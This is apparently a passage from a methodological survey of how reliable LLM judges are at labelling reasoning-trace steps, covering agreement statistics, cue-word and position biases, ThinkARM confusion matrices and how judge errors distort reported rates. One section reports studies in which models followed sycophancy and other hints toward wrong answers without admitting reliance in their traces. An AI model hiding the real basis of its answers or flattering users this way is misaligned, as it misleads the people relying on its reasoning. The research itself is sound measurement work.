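Agreement between the judges and a keyword list can be a warning sign. The words may indicate the behavior, in which case the list would have been enough. Or the judges may be relying on the same words, which is quite likely here because they were given each step without its context. Their prompt also defined reflection as checking earlier reasoning and "stating its own uncertainty", so a confident recalculation may not have counted. To separate these explanations, people could label a sample of steps on which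 the judges and the list disagree, and a sample on which they agree. If the judges are usually right when they disagree with the list, they provide information that the list does not.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are checks. Sixty of these checks contain a cue word, and so do 40 other steps. Three judges that label a step as a check whenever it contains a cue word will agree perfectly, but each will have only 60% recall and 60% precision, and a majority vote won't change any labels. By contrast, three judges that are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no labels and make independent mistakes would reach about 90% accuracy by majority vote.

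Imran and Zaman suggest majority voting when judges agree well, and otherwise statistical methods that estimate each judge's pattern of errors. The basic versions of these methods assume that the judges' errors are independent given the true label. If three judges rely on the word "Wait" and a fourth follows the codebook, the method may well rate the fourth as the least accurate.

High agreement between language models does not establish that they agree with people. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj et al., 2026) reports that two models agreed on 91% of labels for records of AI agents' actions, with a kappa of 0.82. This shows that different models can apply the codebook consistently, but not that a person would apply it the same way. In *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2025), four model judges rated how engaging short stories were. Agreement among the judges was 0.88 on a scale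 where 1 is perfect, but their average agreement with people was only 0.51.

### Other systematic errors and how to test for them

Cue words affect judges in other tasks too. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases such as "wait, let me think" influenced which answer a reasoning model chose as correct or better. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) tests for this by inserting "let me think" between two answers and checking whether the judge's choice changes. A similar test works for step labels. Deleting "Wait" from "Wait, 15 × 17 is 255" doesn't change whether the sentence repeats an earlier calculation, so the label shouldn't change either.

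A less obvious problem is that a step's position may affect its label. Models often check an answer after reaching it, so a judge might label a calculation as a check because it comes late. The direct evidence comes from text other than reasoning steps and concerns an item's position in the prompt. When Xie and Alanwar reordered the other items in a batch, 4.0% of decisions changed for items in the first position, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% for items in four later positions.

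Leniency means assigning a category too readily. Ahtisham and colleagues cite earlier research in which models produced many false positives when labeling classroom talk, for instance by treating any question that started with "Why" as a request for reasoning. In the guidebook experiment, GPT-4.1 overused the Verify category on reasoning traces.

Judges may also favor text from their own model family. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes this bias in judges that choose between answers. A judge that labels steps might instead show it by more readily interpreting a familiar style as careful planning or checking. Luo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 label traces from both Claude and OpenAI models without telling it the models' names. Withholding the names is sensible, but a judge might still recognize the style.

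Each of these errors has a cheap test, which 200 steps are often enough to start with:

| Possible error | How it would appear in step labels | Where researchers have shown it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on cue words | First calculations that open with "Wait" count as checks, and plain checks don't | Other text; agreement with a keyword list suggests it on reasoning traces | Delete cue words from some steps and add them to others |
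| Position | Late calculations count as checks | Other text | Show the same steps and nearby context as if they came early in the trace |
| Carry-over | Long runs of one category | Other text | Replace the earlier labels with plausible wrong ones |
| Leniency | Too many steps in the category of interest | Reasoning traces and other text | Include steps that clearly don't belong and count false alarms |
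| Favoring its own family | More planning or checking in traces from related models | Other text, when choosing between answers | Have judges from two families label traces from both |
| Sensitivity to wording | Shares change when the prompt changes | Reasoning traces and other text | Reword the instructions without changing the rules |
| Category order | The first or last category gains steps | Other text, for rubric levels or options | Shuffle the categories |

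Researchers should first run the unchanged prompt twice. If 5% of labels change between the two runs and 6% change when the categories are reordered, the order hardly matters. If 20% change when "Wait" is deleted, the judge is relying heavily on that word.

Testing whether a judge treats its own model family differently requires comparing the gap between two judges on each family's traces. Suppose judge A labels 12% of steps as checking in its own family's traces and 9% in those of judge B's family, while judge B labels 10% and 11% in the same two sets. Judge A's rate is 2 points higher than judge B's on A's family and 2 points lower on B's. At least one judge is treating the two families differently, but only human labels can show which.

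### What improves agreement

Clearer rules help, as the guidebook experiment showed on reasoning traces. Luo and colleagues found a similar effect with seven of the same categories. Under their expanded prompt, a calculation that tests an earlier result is Verify, while other calculations are generally Implement. Words such as "wait" and "maybe" don't determine the category by themselves. Agreement rose from 83% to 90% on 200 manually reviewed steps. They made these changes together and used the same steps to develop the prompt, so the result doesn't show which change helped or how large the gain would be on new traces.

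Including examples in the prompt helps less consistently. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* reports that examples reduced bias by up to 27% on preference tasks but had inconsistent effects on factual ones. They didn't help every judge in the guidebook experiment either. Hard cases are probably the most useful examples, since a judge can usually label "The answer is 255" without one. A harder case would be a pair of sentences that both open with "Wait", only one of which is a check.

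Zhang, Gao and colleagues tried to recover the reasoning behind human labels. They had a reasoning model rate each text 16 times and explain each rating, then kept the first explanation that led to the human rating. Another model turned these explanations into new codebooks with step-by-step instructions and more detailed rating descriptions. Four judges used them to rate essays, stories, summaries, translations and chatbot responses. The judges' average rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.316 to 0.361, and average agreement among the judges rose from 0.580 to 0.621. For the engaging stories, agreement with people rose slightly while agreement among the judges fell. The researchers suggest that the original codebook may have encouraged a shared bias.

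An explanation that reaches the human label may not match the person's actual reasoning, especially when step labels have few categories. A model that guessed at random between "check" and "not a check" would almost certainly match the human label at least once in 16 attempts, and its explanation could be nonsense. For researchers who build their own reference set, the coders' discussions of their disagreements are a better source of explanations. The researchers can record why the coders settled on each label and turn those reasons into rules and examples.

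## How accurate judges have been, category by category

Judges' agreement with people on labels for reasoning traces ranges from almost perfect to little better than chance, depending on the label. This variation depends less on the choice of judge than one might expect.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, report the best result. They gave models math problems, many unsolvable because a condition was missing or contradicted another, and had Llama-3.3-70B decide whether each trace treated the problem as solvable. On 100 traces, the judge had a kappa of 0.94 with each of two authors, or about three disagreements with each, while the two authors had a kappa of 0.96 with each other.

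Even this label is defined inconsistently. The paper describes it as the trace's dominant behavior, but the judge is prompted to label the model's final position. A model that works on a problem for 80 sentences and then declares it unsolvable would get a different label under each definition. The authors labeled from the judge's prompt, so the high kappa probably reflects agreement about the final position.

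At the low end of accuracy, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) labels the kinds of behavior that occur in each step of an AI agent's work. GPT-OSS-120B and one person labeled the same 56 steps, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The judge found planning in 22 steps and the person found it in 11. These figures imply that they agreed on only 7 planning steps, so the person did not find planning in about two thirds of the steps where the judge did. The sample is tiny and another person might have agreed with the judge, but these labels are too unreliable to build a steering vector from.

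*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to sort wrong answers to medical questions into two failure types, wrong facts and broken logic. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 88% of Haiku's "wrong facts" labels but only 44% of its "broken logic" labels. The paper's kappa of 0.30 measures agreement between these two models, not between a model and a person. Two clinical students who couldn't see the labels agreed with Haiku more often on broken logic, at 71%, although their sample deliberately included extra borderline cases. Opus is the stronger model, but here it seems to have been further from the students' judgments than Haiku was.

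Two more studies fall between these extremes. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how AI agents solve problems with checkable answers, sorts spans of text into six step types. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) labels the relation between two steps, such as whether one is inferred from the other or repeats it. The table lists these results alongside those of studies from earlier sections, but leaves out checks in which people saw the judge's label first.

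| Study | Judge | What gets a label | Categories | Sample | Judge's kappa | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiros and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Trace | 2 | 100 traces | 0.94 with each person | 0.96 |
| Li, Fan and colleagues | GPT-5 | Sentence | 8 | 7,799 sentences | 0.83 with the human labels | No figure |
| *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning* | Llama-3.1-8B | Pair of steps | 6 | 95 pairs | 0.82 with combined labels | 0.81 |
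| Jeong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Span | 8 | 84 spans | 0.72 with the majority | 0.67 (Fleiss) |
| *AlphaDiana* | GPT-5.6-sol | Span | 6 | 120 spans | 0.64 with each person on average, 0.87 with the majority | 0.47 |
| Ramineni and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Trace | Eight yes-or-no labels | 100 traces | 0.07 to 0.84 | No figure |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | GPT-OSS-120B | Agent step | Yes or no for each behavior | 56 steps | 0.11 to 0.43 for grounding, retrieval, reasoning and planning | One person only |
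| Liu | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Trace | 2 | 500 traces | 0.30 with another judge | 0.61 with a third category included |

### Why the results differ so much

Part of the spread comes from what the judge is compared with. In *AlphaDiana*, the same judge labels score 0.64 against individual people and 0.87 against the majority. A majority vote cancels some individual mistakes. It also drops the spans on which no two people agreed, which are presumably the hardest. The 0.87 is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.22 for planning, which rests on one person's labels.

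Accuracy also depends on what is being labeled. Judges do well when the text states it outright. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, the judge and a person agreed across all 150 paragraphs on which ones stated the final move. In 97% of cases where the judge found a move under consideration, it also correctly recorded how many turns ahead the move was.

Agreement between human and LLM-judge labels drops as a label requires more interpretation, even on the same traces. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two sets of labels on 99 traces about moral dilemmas. Kappa was 0.71 for whether the model leaned toward a verdict in the first third of its analysis, 0.65 for whether it later checked its reasoning, and 0.58 for whether that check was strong or weak.

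Ramineni and colleagues found a much wider range with a single judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. Its kappa was 0.84 for whether a trace brings in outside knowledge about social groups, which is usually clear from the wording. Kappa was 0.64 for overthinking, which their codebook defines partly as returning to the same answer options more than three times. For "unresolved", the judge was right on 77% of traces, but kappa was 0.07. Accuracy was 84% for both unsupported assumptions about a group and acknowledging possible bias, but kappa was 0.65 for the first and 0.46 for the second.

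A stronger judge helped only slightly in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*. Claude Fable, a far more capable model than Llama-3.1-8B, labeled the same 95 pairs of steps and matched each of the two people on just one more pair than the smaller model did. There wasn't much room to improve, because the two people agreed with each other on only 84% of pairs. The 0.82 is encouraging only for short traces, because the sample left out long ones, which were too costly to label, and with them nearly all cases of repetition.

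GPT-5.6-sol, another 2026 model, agreed with the human annotators in *AlphaDiana* more than the annotators agreed with each other. It may have applied the definitions more carefully than any one annotator, or it may have relied more consistently on a cue they all used. In the study's second phase, annotators saw the machine's labels, and average agreement with the judge was 67%, compared with 76% in the first phase. This doesn't fit the usual finding that visible labels inflate agreement, but the second phase used different spans, which may have been harder.

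Even newer judges often disagree with a person when the target is poorly defined. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a person and several models each tried to name the step at which an AI agent's failed attempt went wrong, which is a different and harder task than labeling a step's function. The person gave the same answer as Claude Opus 5.5 on 15 of 30 attempts and the same answer as GPT-6 Astra on 5. In some of the 15, the person and Opus probably both found no mistake, since they named steps within one step of each other on only 12 attempts.

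But the person's choices were not a reliable standard either. The study also estimated how the agent's chances of success changed along the way. Only 2 of the 23 steps the person named fell in the stretch that these estimates marked as decisive, and 10 came after the point of no return, so a judge that matched the person perfectly would still have been mostly wrong by the study's own estimates.

### ThinkARM: four judges on the same sentences

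The most detailed evidence on step labels comes from Li, Fan and colleagues, who label traces using a framework called ThinkARM. It uses the SAT study's seven sentence categories and adds Answer, for sentences that state a solution to the problem. Analyze is for inferences without calculation, Implement for calculations, Plan for stating the next step, and Explore for trying out an idea tentatively.

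Four judges labeled the same human-labeled sentences. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 86.3% and a kappa of 0.83, GPT-4.1 had 86.1% and 0.83, Gemini-2.5-Flash had 82.9% and 0.79, and Gemini-2.5-Pro had 80.9% and 0.76. Li and colleagues chose GPT-5 to label the full set of 410,991 sentences because it had the highest agreement with the human labels, though it matched them on just 18 more sentences than GPT-4.1.

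The paper gives the size of the human-labeled set as 7,067 sentences, but each of its four confusion matrices adds up to 7,799, and the overall accuracies follow from that larger total. Assigning 7,067 sentences to reasoning models and the remaining 732 to non-reasoning models gives almost exactly the separate accuracies reported for the two groups, though the count for GPT-4.1 is off by one sentence. So 7,067 is probably the total for reasoning models alone, and the mistake is harmless.

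A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't make clear how people made the labels. It describes the set as both "human-verified" and manually annotated. "Human-verified" could mean that people corrected a model's draft, which would be an easier test for a judge. The paper also doesn't give the number of annotators or how often they agreed, so readers can't tell whether 86% is close to what a second person would achieve.

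The sentences people labeled also come from only nine problems. Nine typical problems would account for about 37,000 of the 410,991 sentences, nearly five times as many as people labeled. If Li and colleagues labeled all the traces from these problems, as they write, the traces must have been unusually short. The judges may do worse on longer traces, where a sentence can refer back to something hundreds of sentences earlier.

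GPT-4.1 did much worse in the earlier SAT study, with 68% accuracy on sentences, although the categories were nearly the same and it also had a guidebook. The refined guidebook probably explains some of the improvement. Different annotators, different traces and possibly a different way of making the human labels may explain the rest, but the evidence in the two papers isn't enough to separate these causes.

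### Nearly equal scores, different descriptions

The matrices let us compare GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 category by category. The counts below are of sentences that people and each judge put in a category.

| Category | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5 recall / precision | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implement | 2,666 | 2,976 | 95.3% / 85.4% | 2,670 | 91.8% / 91.7% |
| Analyze | 1,407 | 1,115 | 73.3% / 92.5% | 1,561 | 86.6% / 78.1% |
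| Verify | 1,148 | 1,249 | 86.8% / 79.7% | 855 | 68.1% / 91.5% |
| Plan | 774 | 637 | 75.5% / 91.7% | 890 | 87.9% / 76.4% |
| Explore | 654 | 677 | 90.8% / 87.7% | 562 | 78.6% / 91.5% |
| Monitor | 445 | 392 | 72.4% / 82.1% | 521 | 91.9% / 78.5% |
| Answer | 416 | 458 | 97.4% / 88.4% | 411 | 93.5% / 94.6% |
| Read | 289 | 295 | 89.6% / 87.8% | 329 | 94.8% / 83.3% |

The two kappas differ by 0.001, but the judges label the traces differently. People put 14.7% of the sentences in Verify, GPT-5 puts 16.0% there and GPT-4.1 puts 11.0%. With the same traces and guidebook, a study that used GPT-5 would report 46% more Verify sentences than one that used GPT-4.1, and both could cite practically the same kappa. GPT-5 must have put at least 394 sentences in Verify that GPT-4.1 put in other categories.

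Calculating kappa for Verify alone, as an earlier section recommends for rare categories, helps only a little. It is 0.80 for GPT-5 and 0.75 for GPT-4.1, both "substantial" on the usual scale. One judge overcounts checks and the other undercounts them, which is visible in the two totals, or in recall and precision, but not in kappa.

GPT-5 applies Verify broadly and wrongly includes 253 sentences, mostly from Implement (86), Analyze (67) and Monitor (53). GPT-4.1 applies it narrowly and misses 366 checks, labeling 151 of them Analyze, 67 Plan and 64 Monitor. Some of the 67 labeled Plan may be sentences such as "let's verify", which sound like plans but count as Verify under the guidebook. Like the cautious judge in the first section, GPT-4.1 is better for collecting examples for a steering vector, while GPT-5 gives a better estimate of how much checking goes on.

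The Gemini models widen the range further. Gemini-2.5-Pro labels 18.1% of the sentences as Verify, partly because it gives that label to 133 of the 445 Monitor sentences. It labels only 248 sentences as Monitor, less than half as many as GPT-4.1. A claim about how often models pause to say "Hmm" or "Wait" would therefore depend mostly on which judge the researchers picked.

GPT-4.1's bias in counting checks changed direction between two studies, so researchers can't measure it once and correct for it. It overcounted checks by about 40% in the SAT study but undercounted them by about 26% on the ThinkARM sentences. The two studies used different guidebooks, annotators and traces, and a correction based on the first would have made the undercount in the second worse.

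The same caution applies to *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026), which reports a kappa of 0.816 between human and model labels of reasoning actions in programming traces, and concludes that its labels are reliable. Two sets of labels with that kappa could still differ quite a bit in the share of labels that any one action receives.

### The pairs that judges confuse

Most of the disagreements between human and judge labels in ThinkARM involve three categories. Each row below shows how many sentences people put in one category and a judge put in another.

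| People's label → judge's label | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze → Implement | 225 | 101 | 149 | 146 |
| Implement → Analyze | 15 | 102 | 68 | 94 |
| Verify → Implement | 89 | 56 | 57 | 117 |
| Implement → Verify | 86 | 45 | 183 | 127 |
| Verify → Analyze | 25 | 151 | 95 | 92 |
| Analyze → Verify | 67 | 13 | 63 | 92 |

These six kinds of error make up 43% to 48% of each judge's mistakes. The three categories contain two thirds of the sentences, so they would account for a large share of the errors anyway.

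Li and colleagues point out that GPT-5's two largest confusions, Analyze labeled as Implement and Verify labeled as Implement, affect only 4.4% of the dataset, and they consider the labels reliable enough for their analyses. But the 225 Analyze sentences labeled as Implement make up 16% of the Analyze category, which matters more to a researcher who studies analysis. Li and colleagues also write that the better judges make the same types of errors as the weaker ones, only fewer. The judges do have trouble with the same pairs of categories, but their errors run in different directions, which affects the category totals. GPT-4.1 labels 151 Verify sentences as Analyze and 13 Analyze sentences as Verify, while GPT-5 mislabels more Analyze sentences as Verify than the reverse.

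Other studies have found pairs with the same kind of overlap:

- **Correcting an error and changing strategy.** Three small judges labeled every sentence of the traces in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), with a kappa of 0.72 between them. They disagreed most about sentences that admit a mistake, such as "That can't be right, so let's use substitution", which does both things at once.
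- **Wrong facts and broken logic.** This was the main source of disagreement in Liu's medical traces, for the clinical students as well as for the judges. If a model misremembers what a drug does and then draws a conclusion from it, either label is defensible.
- **Planning and reasoning.** Human coders in the *ReasoningFlow* study split over whether "we can use the midpoint formula" plans a step or takes one.
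- **Doubting and checking.** All four ThinkARM judges confused Monitor with Verify, which is unsurprising when "Wait" can be a pause or the start of a check.
- **Types of mismatch between a trace and the model's internal answer.** *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) sorts these into five types. Three people reached an AC1 of 0.71, and most of their disagreements fell on one pair of types that the paper had already found to overlap.

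### Judge error or overlapping categories?

When a judge confuses two categories, it may have misread the sentence, or the codebook may allow both labels. A better judge may reduce misreadings, but where the codebook allows both labels, it can at most learn to copy the annotators' habits.

For analysis and computing, at least some of the disagreement between annotators and judges comes from conflicting entries in the ThinkARM guidebook. The entry for Plan assigns sentences like "Let's denote..." to Analyze, because they introduce a variable, but the entry for Implement lists "Let's denote x=10..." as a typical phrase. The entry for Analyze covers introducing necessary symbols, but assigns basic notation to Implement. Such sentences are common in mathematical traces, and an annotator and a judge could label every one differently while both following the guidebook.

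Checking and computing overlap for a similar reason. The guidebook lists "Plugging it back in..." as a sign of Verify and "Substituting x=2, we get..." as a sign of Implement, but a model that substitutes its answer into the original equation is doing both. The SAT study could label the paragraph as a check and the sentence as a calculation. ThinkARM dropped the paragraph labels to simplify comparisons, so each of these sentences now gets only one of the two labels.

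Overlap of this kind can produce a large, consistent bias, which is worse for most purposes than scattered mistakes. GPT-5 assigned Implement to 225 sentences that the annotators had labeled Analyze, and made the reverse change only 15 times. For GPT-4.1, the counts were 101 and 102. GPT-5's pattern is what we would see if the annotators usually labeled new notation Analyze and GPT-5 usually labeled it Implement. So the codebook may determine where the disagreements occur, while the judge's own tendencies determine their direction.

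Agreement between people gives a rough idea of how much ambiguity to expect. In the studies that report both figures, judges mostly did about as well as people or somewhat better. The figures ranged from 0.94 for judges and 0.96 for people on solvable problems to 0.64 for judges and 0.47 for people on the spans in *AlphaDiana*. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) labels chatbots' replies to users who disagree with them. For a fine distinction about what happens to the disputed claim, it reports a kappa of 0.52 between judge and human and 0.54 between two people, and it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the distinction itself.

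Equal kappas don't prove that guess, though it is reasonable, because the judge's mistakes may fall on different replies from the ones people disagree about. Jeong and colleagues' data allow an item-by-item comparison, and in them one annotator had sided with GPT-5 on 7 of its 20 misses. By that measure, about a third of the misses involved a real difference of opinion, but with only 20 misses the true fraction could easily be a quarter or a half.

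Xu and colleagues, whose formula for dividing errors between judge and task has the weakness described earlier, also separate near misses, where a label is one level off on an ordered scale, from mistakes of two levels or more. In one of their four education tasks, rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said, people's errors were mostly near misses, and the judge improved substantially when the researchers used 200 more labeled examples to tune its prompt. When the task was sorting the moves a tutor makes in a dialogue, people made mostly larger errors, and better prompts hardly helped the judge.

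Step categories have no order, so the method doesn't transfer directly. The practical advice may still apply: examples can show a judge where a boundary lies, but they can't fix a definition that people interpret differently. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from two annotators and 20 to 40 items per task.

For ThinkARM, two new people could answer the question by labeling the 225 disputed sentences without seeing either existing label. At ten seconds a sentence, this would take each of them under 40 minutes. If they sided with the original annotators, GPT-5 was wrong; if they sided with GPT-5, the reference labels were wrong; and if they split, the guidebook needs a rule. They should also label some undisputed sentences from both categories, so that they can't guess that every sentence is hard.

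Merging overlapping categories can also improve agreement. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the plans that AI agents wrote before bidding, and compared its labels with those from a fixed set of rules. Kappa was 0.36 with ten categories, 0.45 after merging two pairs of neighboring categories, and 0.55 with a few broad categories. Much of the disagreement was evidently between neighboring categories, though 0.55 is still low. No people labeled the plans, so the rules may have been wrong as often as the judge.

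In ThinkARM, merging Analyze and Implement would raise GPT-5's accuracy from 86.3% to 89.4%. Kappa would rise only from 0.83 to 0.84, because the merged category would contain more than half the sentences, which increases chance agreement. The merger would also erase the difference between thinking about a problem and calculating, which is one of the things the study was designed to measure. It would not help a researcher interested in checking, because GPT-5 would still label 1,249 sentences as Verify, while people labeled 1,148. A written rule for labeling calculations inside a check, followed by new labels from both the people and the judge, would help that researcher more.

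## When judge errors change rates and comparisons

Many findings about reasoning traces are rates, such as the share of a model's steps that are checks. The rate that a judge reports depends on the true rate, the judge's recall and its false-positive rate, which is the share of the other steps that it wrongly labels as checks:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

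On the human-labeled sentences in the ThinkARM study, GPT-5 had a recall of 86.8% and a false-positive rate of 3.8% for the Verify label. At those rates, if 10% of a model's steps are Verify steps, GPT-5 would label 12.1% of all steps as Verify (0.868 × 0.10 + 0.038 × 0.90).

When a category is uncommon, a judge's false positives distort its observed rate far more than misses do. At a true rate of 10%, a one-point increase in the judge's false-positive rate raises the observed rate by 0.9 percentage points, while a one-point increase in recall raises it by only 0.1.

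The same formula can be written as

observed rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × true rate

Statisticians call the difference in brackets Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth, and 0.83 here. If the judge makes errors at the same rates in two models, subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels the false-positive term and leaves 0.83 times the true difference. Suppose one model checks in 10% of its steps and another in 20%. The observed rates would be 12.1% and 20.4%, a difference of 8.3 points instead of 10. The ratio also drops, from 2 to 1.7, because false positives inflate the lower rate proportionally more.

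Equal error is fairly benign. It understates real differences, but it can't create one or change which model comes first.

### When the error rates differ between groups

Now suppose that both models check in 10% of their steps, but the second opens many of its first calculations with "Wait", and the judge mistakes more of them for checks. The judge then has differential error, with a false-positive rate of 3.8% for the first model and 8% for the second. The observed rates are 12.1% and 15.9%, so the study reports that the second model checks 31% more often, although the true rates are equal.

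More data would not remove the false difference. With 100,000 steps from each model, the usual margin of error for the difference would be about 0.3 points, so the false result would look very precise. Both kappas, 0.76 and 0.62, would still count as "substantial". Differential error can also reverse a real difference. If the first model actually checked in 14% of its steps, the judge's labels would give 15.4% for the first model and 15.9% for the second, even though the second checks less often.

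Even an annotator with 95% accuracy can badly bias a result if its errors are related to the variables under study, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*. For example, a judge might make only false positives on one model and only misses on another. If 10% of each model's steps are checks and the judge labels 95% of each model's steps correctly, it will report rates of 15% and 5%. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the general condition for avoiding this bias in a regression on model-made labels: the errors must average zero for every combination of the variables compared.

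GPT-5's labels suggest that its error rates vary by model. If it always labeled 3.8% of non-checks as Verify, no model's Verify share could be below 3.8%. But Li and colleagues report 3.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B, and 0.00% for Qwen-3-32B in its non-reasoning mode on 50 easier problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The 3.8% minimum is only approximate, because the reported shares are of tokens and the error rates are for sentences, but a share of zero is hard to reconcile with a constant false-positive rate.

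Without collecting new labels, a researcher can calculate how much the judge's error rates would have to differ between models to produce the whole reported gap. Across seven reasoning models, GPT-5 labeled between 8.9% and 12.0% of tokens as Verify. A difference of about 3.4 percentage points in the false-positive rate would be enough to produce that range, so ranking these models by how much they check seems unwise without further evidence.

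Li and colleagues also compare a small reasoning model with three models trained to reason more briefly. The Verify label covers 11.4% of the original model's tokens and 7.0%, 8.4% and 9.9% of the others'. They conclude that methods for shortening traces can selectively suppress checking. But if GPT-5 had a false-positive rate of 3.8% on the original model's traces and zero on the shorter ones, the reported share would fall from 11.4% to 8.0% with no change in checking. That assumption is extreme, but it could account for the drops to 8.4% and 9.9%. The drop to 7.0% would also require lower recall on the shorter traces, so it is the most likely of the three to be real.

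Shrinkage matters more when a study reports no difference. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) tests a training method that shortens traces and finds that the shares of the eight ThinkARM categories hardly change. It measures the shares with a classifier that was trained on ThinkARM's labels and sees only a sentence and the one before it. On 18,000 new sentences, the classifier has a kappa of 0.754 with ThinkARM's labels. The number of models covered suggests that those labels came from GPT-5. If so, the measurement contains both GPT-5's errors and the classifier's. Suppose J is 0.75 between the classifier and GPT-5 and 0.83 between GPT-5 and people. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the values multiply to 0.62, and a real change of 5 points would appear as about 3. The shares may well be stable, but this measurement would understate any change in them.

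Testing directly for differential error requires more human labels from each group than most studies have. A researcher needs about 490 non-checks from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 3.8% and 8%, even if the steps are independent.

### Three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much a rate can depend on the classifier. Its labels are a single yes or no for each whole trace rather than for each step.

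The traces come from 12 open-weight reasoning models answering 498 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion (a sycophancy hint) or a claim that the model had chosen that answer before (a consistency hint). In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then measured how often the trace acknowledged the hint, using three classifiers:

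- a list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested"
- a pipeline that applies the same list, then sends any trace without a match to three language models, which vote
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer

The share of traces labeled as acknowledging the hint was 74.4% with the list, 82.6% with the pipeline and 69.7% with Sonnet. The differences were much larger for some kinds of hint than for others.

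| Hint | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet | Only pipeline said yes | Only Sonnet said yes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

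(Young's rates for the pattern list by hint type average about 82%, not 74.4%, so one set of figures must be wrong. The comparison between the pipeline and Sonnet doesn't depend on them.)

Of the sycophancy-hint traces that Sonnet labeled "no," the pipeline labeled 94% "yes." For grader hints, the two classifiers had similar totals, which Young describes as near agreement, but they disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 traces. The totals were close because most of these disagreements canceled out.

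The order of the models also changed. Qwen3.5-27B ranked 1st under the pipeline, at 98.9%, and 7th under Sonnet, at 68.3%, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from 9th to 3rd. Shifting or scaling every model's rate in the same way would have kept the order, so the relation between the two classifiers' rates must vary by model. This may be partly because some models followed more sycophancy hints than others, and the classifiers differ most on those hints.

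Young's main study of the same traces, *Lie to Me* (2026), reports that models acknowledge sycophancy and consistency hints least often, based on Sonnet's labels. Under the pipeline, models acknowledge sycophancy hints most often.

Young argues that the gap arises because the classifiers measure different things, not because of measurement error. In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions that a professor suggested B, analyzes the problem, and writes that it also arrives at B. The pattern list counts this as acknowledgment because the trace mentions the hint, but Sonnet does not because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for its answer. Either reading is defensible, and one would expect the 883-to-2 split if one definition were a stricter version of the other.

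That explanation works well for sycophancy hints but doesn't account for all the disagreements. A trace that gives the hint as its reason must also mention the hint, so under these two definitions Sonnet should never label a trace positive when the pipeline labels it negative. It did so 722 times, in 7% of all traces. At least one classifier must have been wrong in each of those cases. The pattern list may have missed an unusual wording, and the three models in the pipeline received only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning. Sonnet may also have overinterpreted some traces. In one of Young's examples, it counted a reference to the "expected format" as acknowledging a metadata hint.

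Different definitions therefore probably explain most of the gap for sycophancy hints, and ordinary error explains some of the rest. The study has no human labels, so it can't show how much each contributes. People could label a few hundred of the disputed traces twice, once for whether the trace mentions the hint and once for whether it gives the hint as a reason. If their labels matched the pipeline's on the first question and Sonnet's on the second, Young's explanation would hold.

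Researchers can use human labels to correct a judge's errors, but no correction can turn a rate of mentions into a rate of admitted reliance. They have to choose which rate to measure and name it accurately.

### How often judge labels lead to the wrong conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labels made by a language model change a study's conclusion. The title alludes to "p-hacking", where a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. Here the choices that matter are the model and the prompt.

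Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labeling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They wrote 2,361 hypotheses comparing two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Eighteen models, each given several prompts, produced 13 million labels. The researchers tested each hypothesis once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed no significant difference where the human labels did, or showed the difference in the opposite direction.

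Labels from GPT-4o, the best model in the study, showed a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The average error rate across the two kinds of comparison was 31%, compared with 50% for the smallest models and about 62% for conclusions picked at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40% on average.

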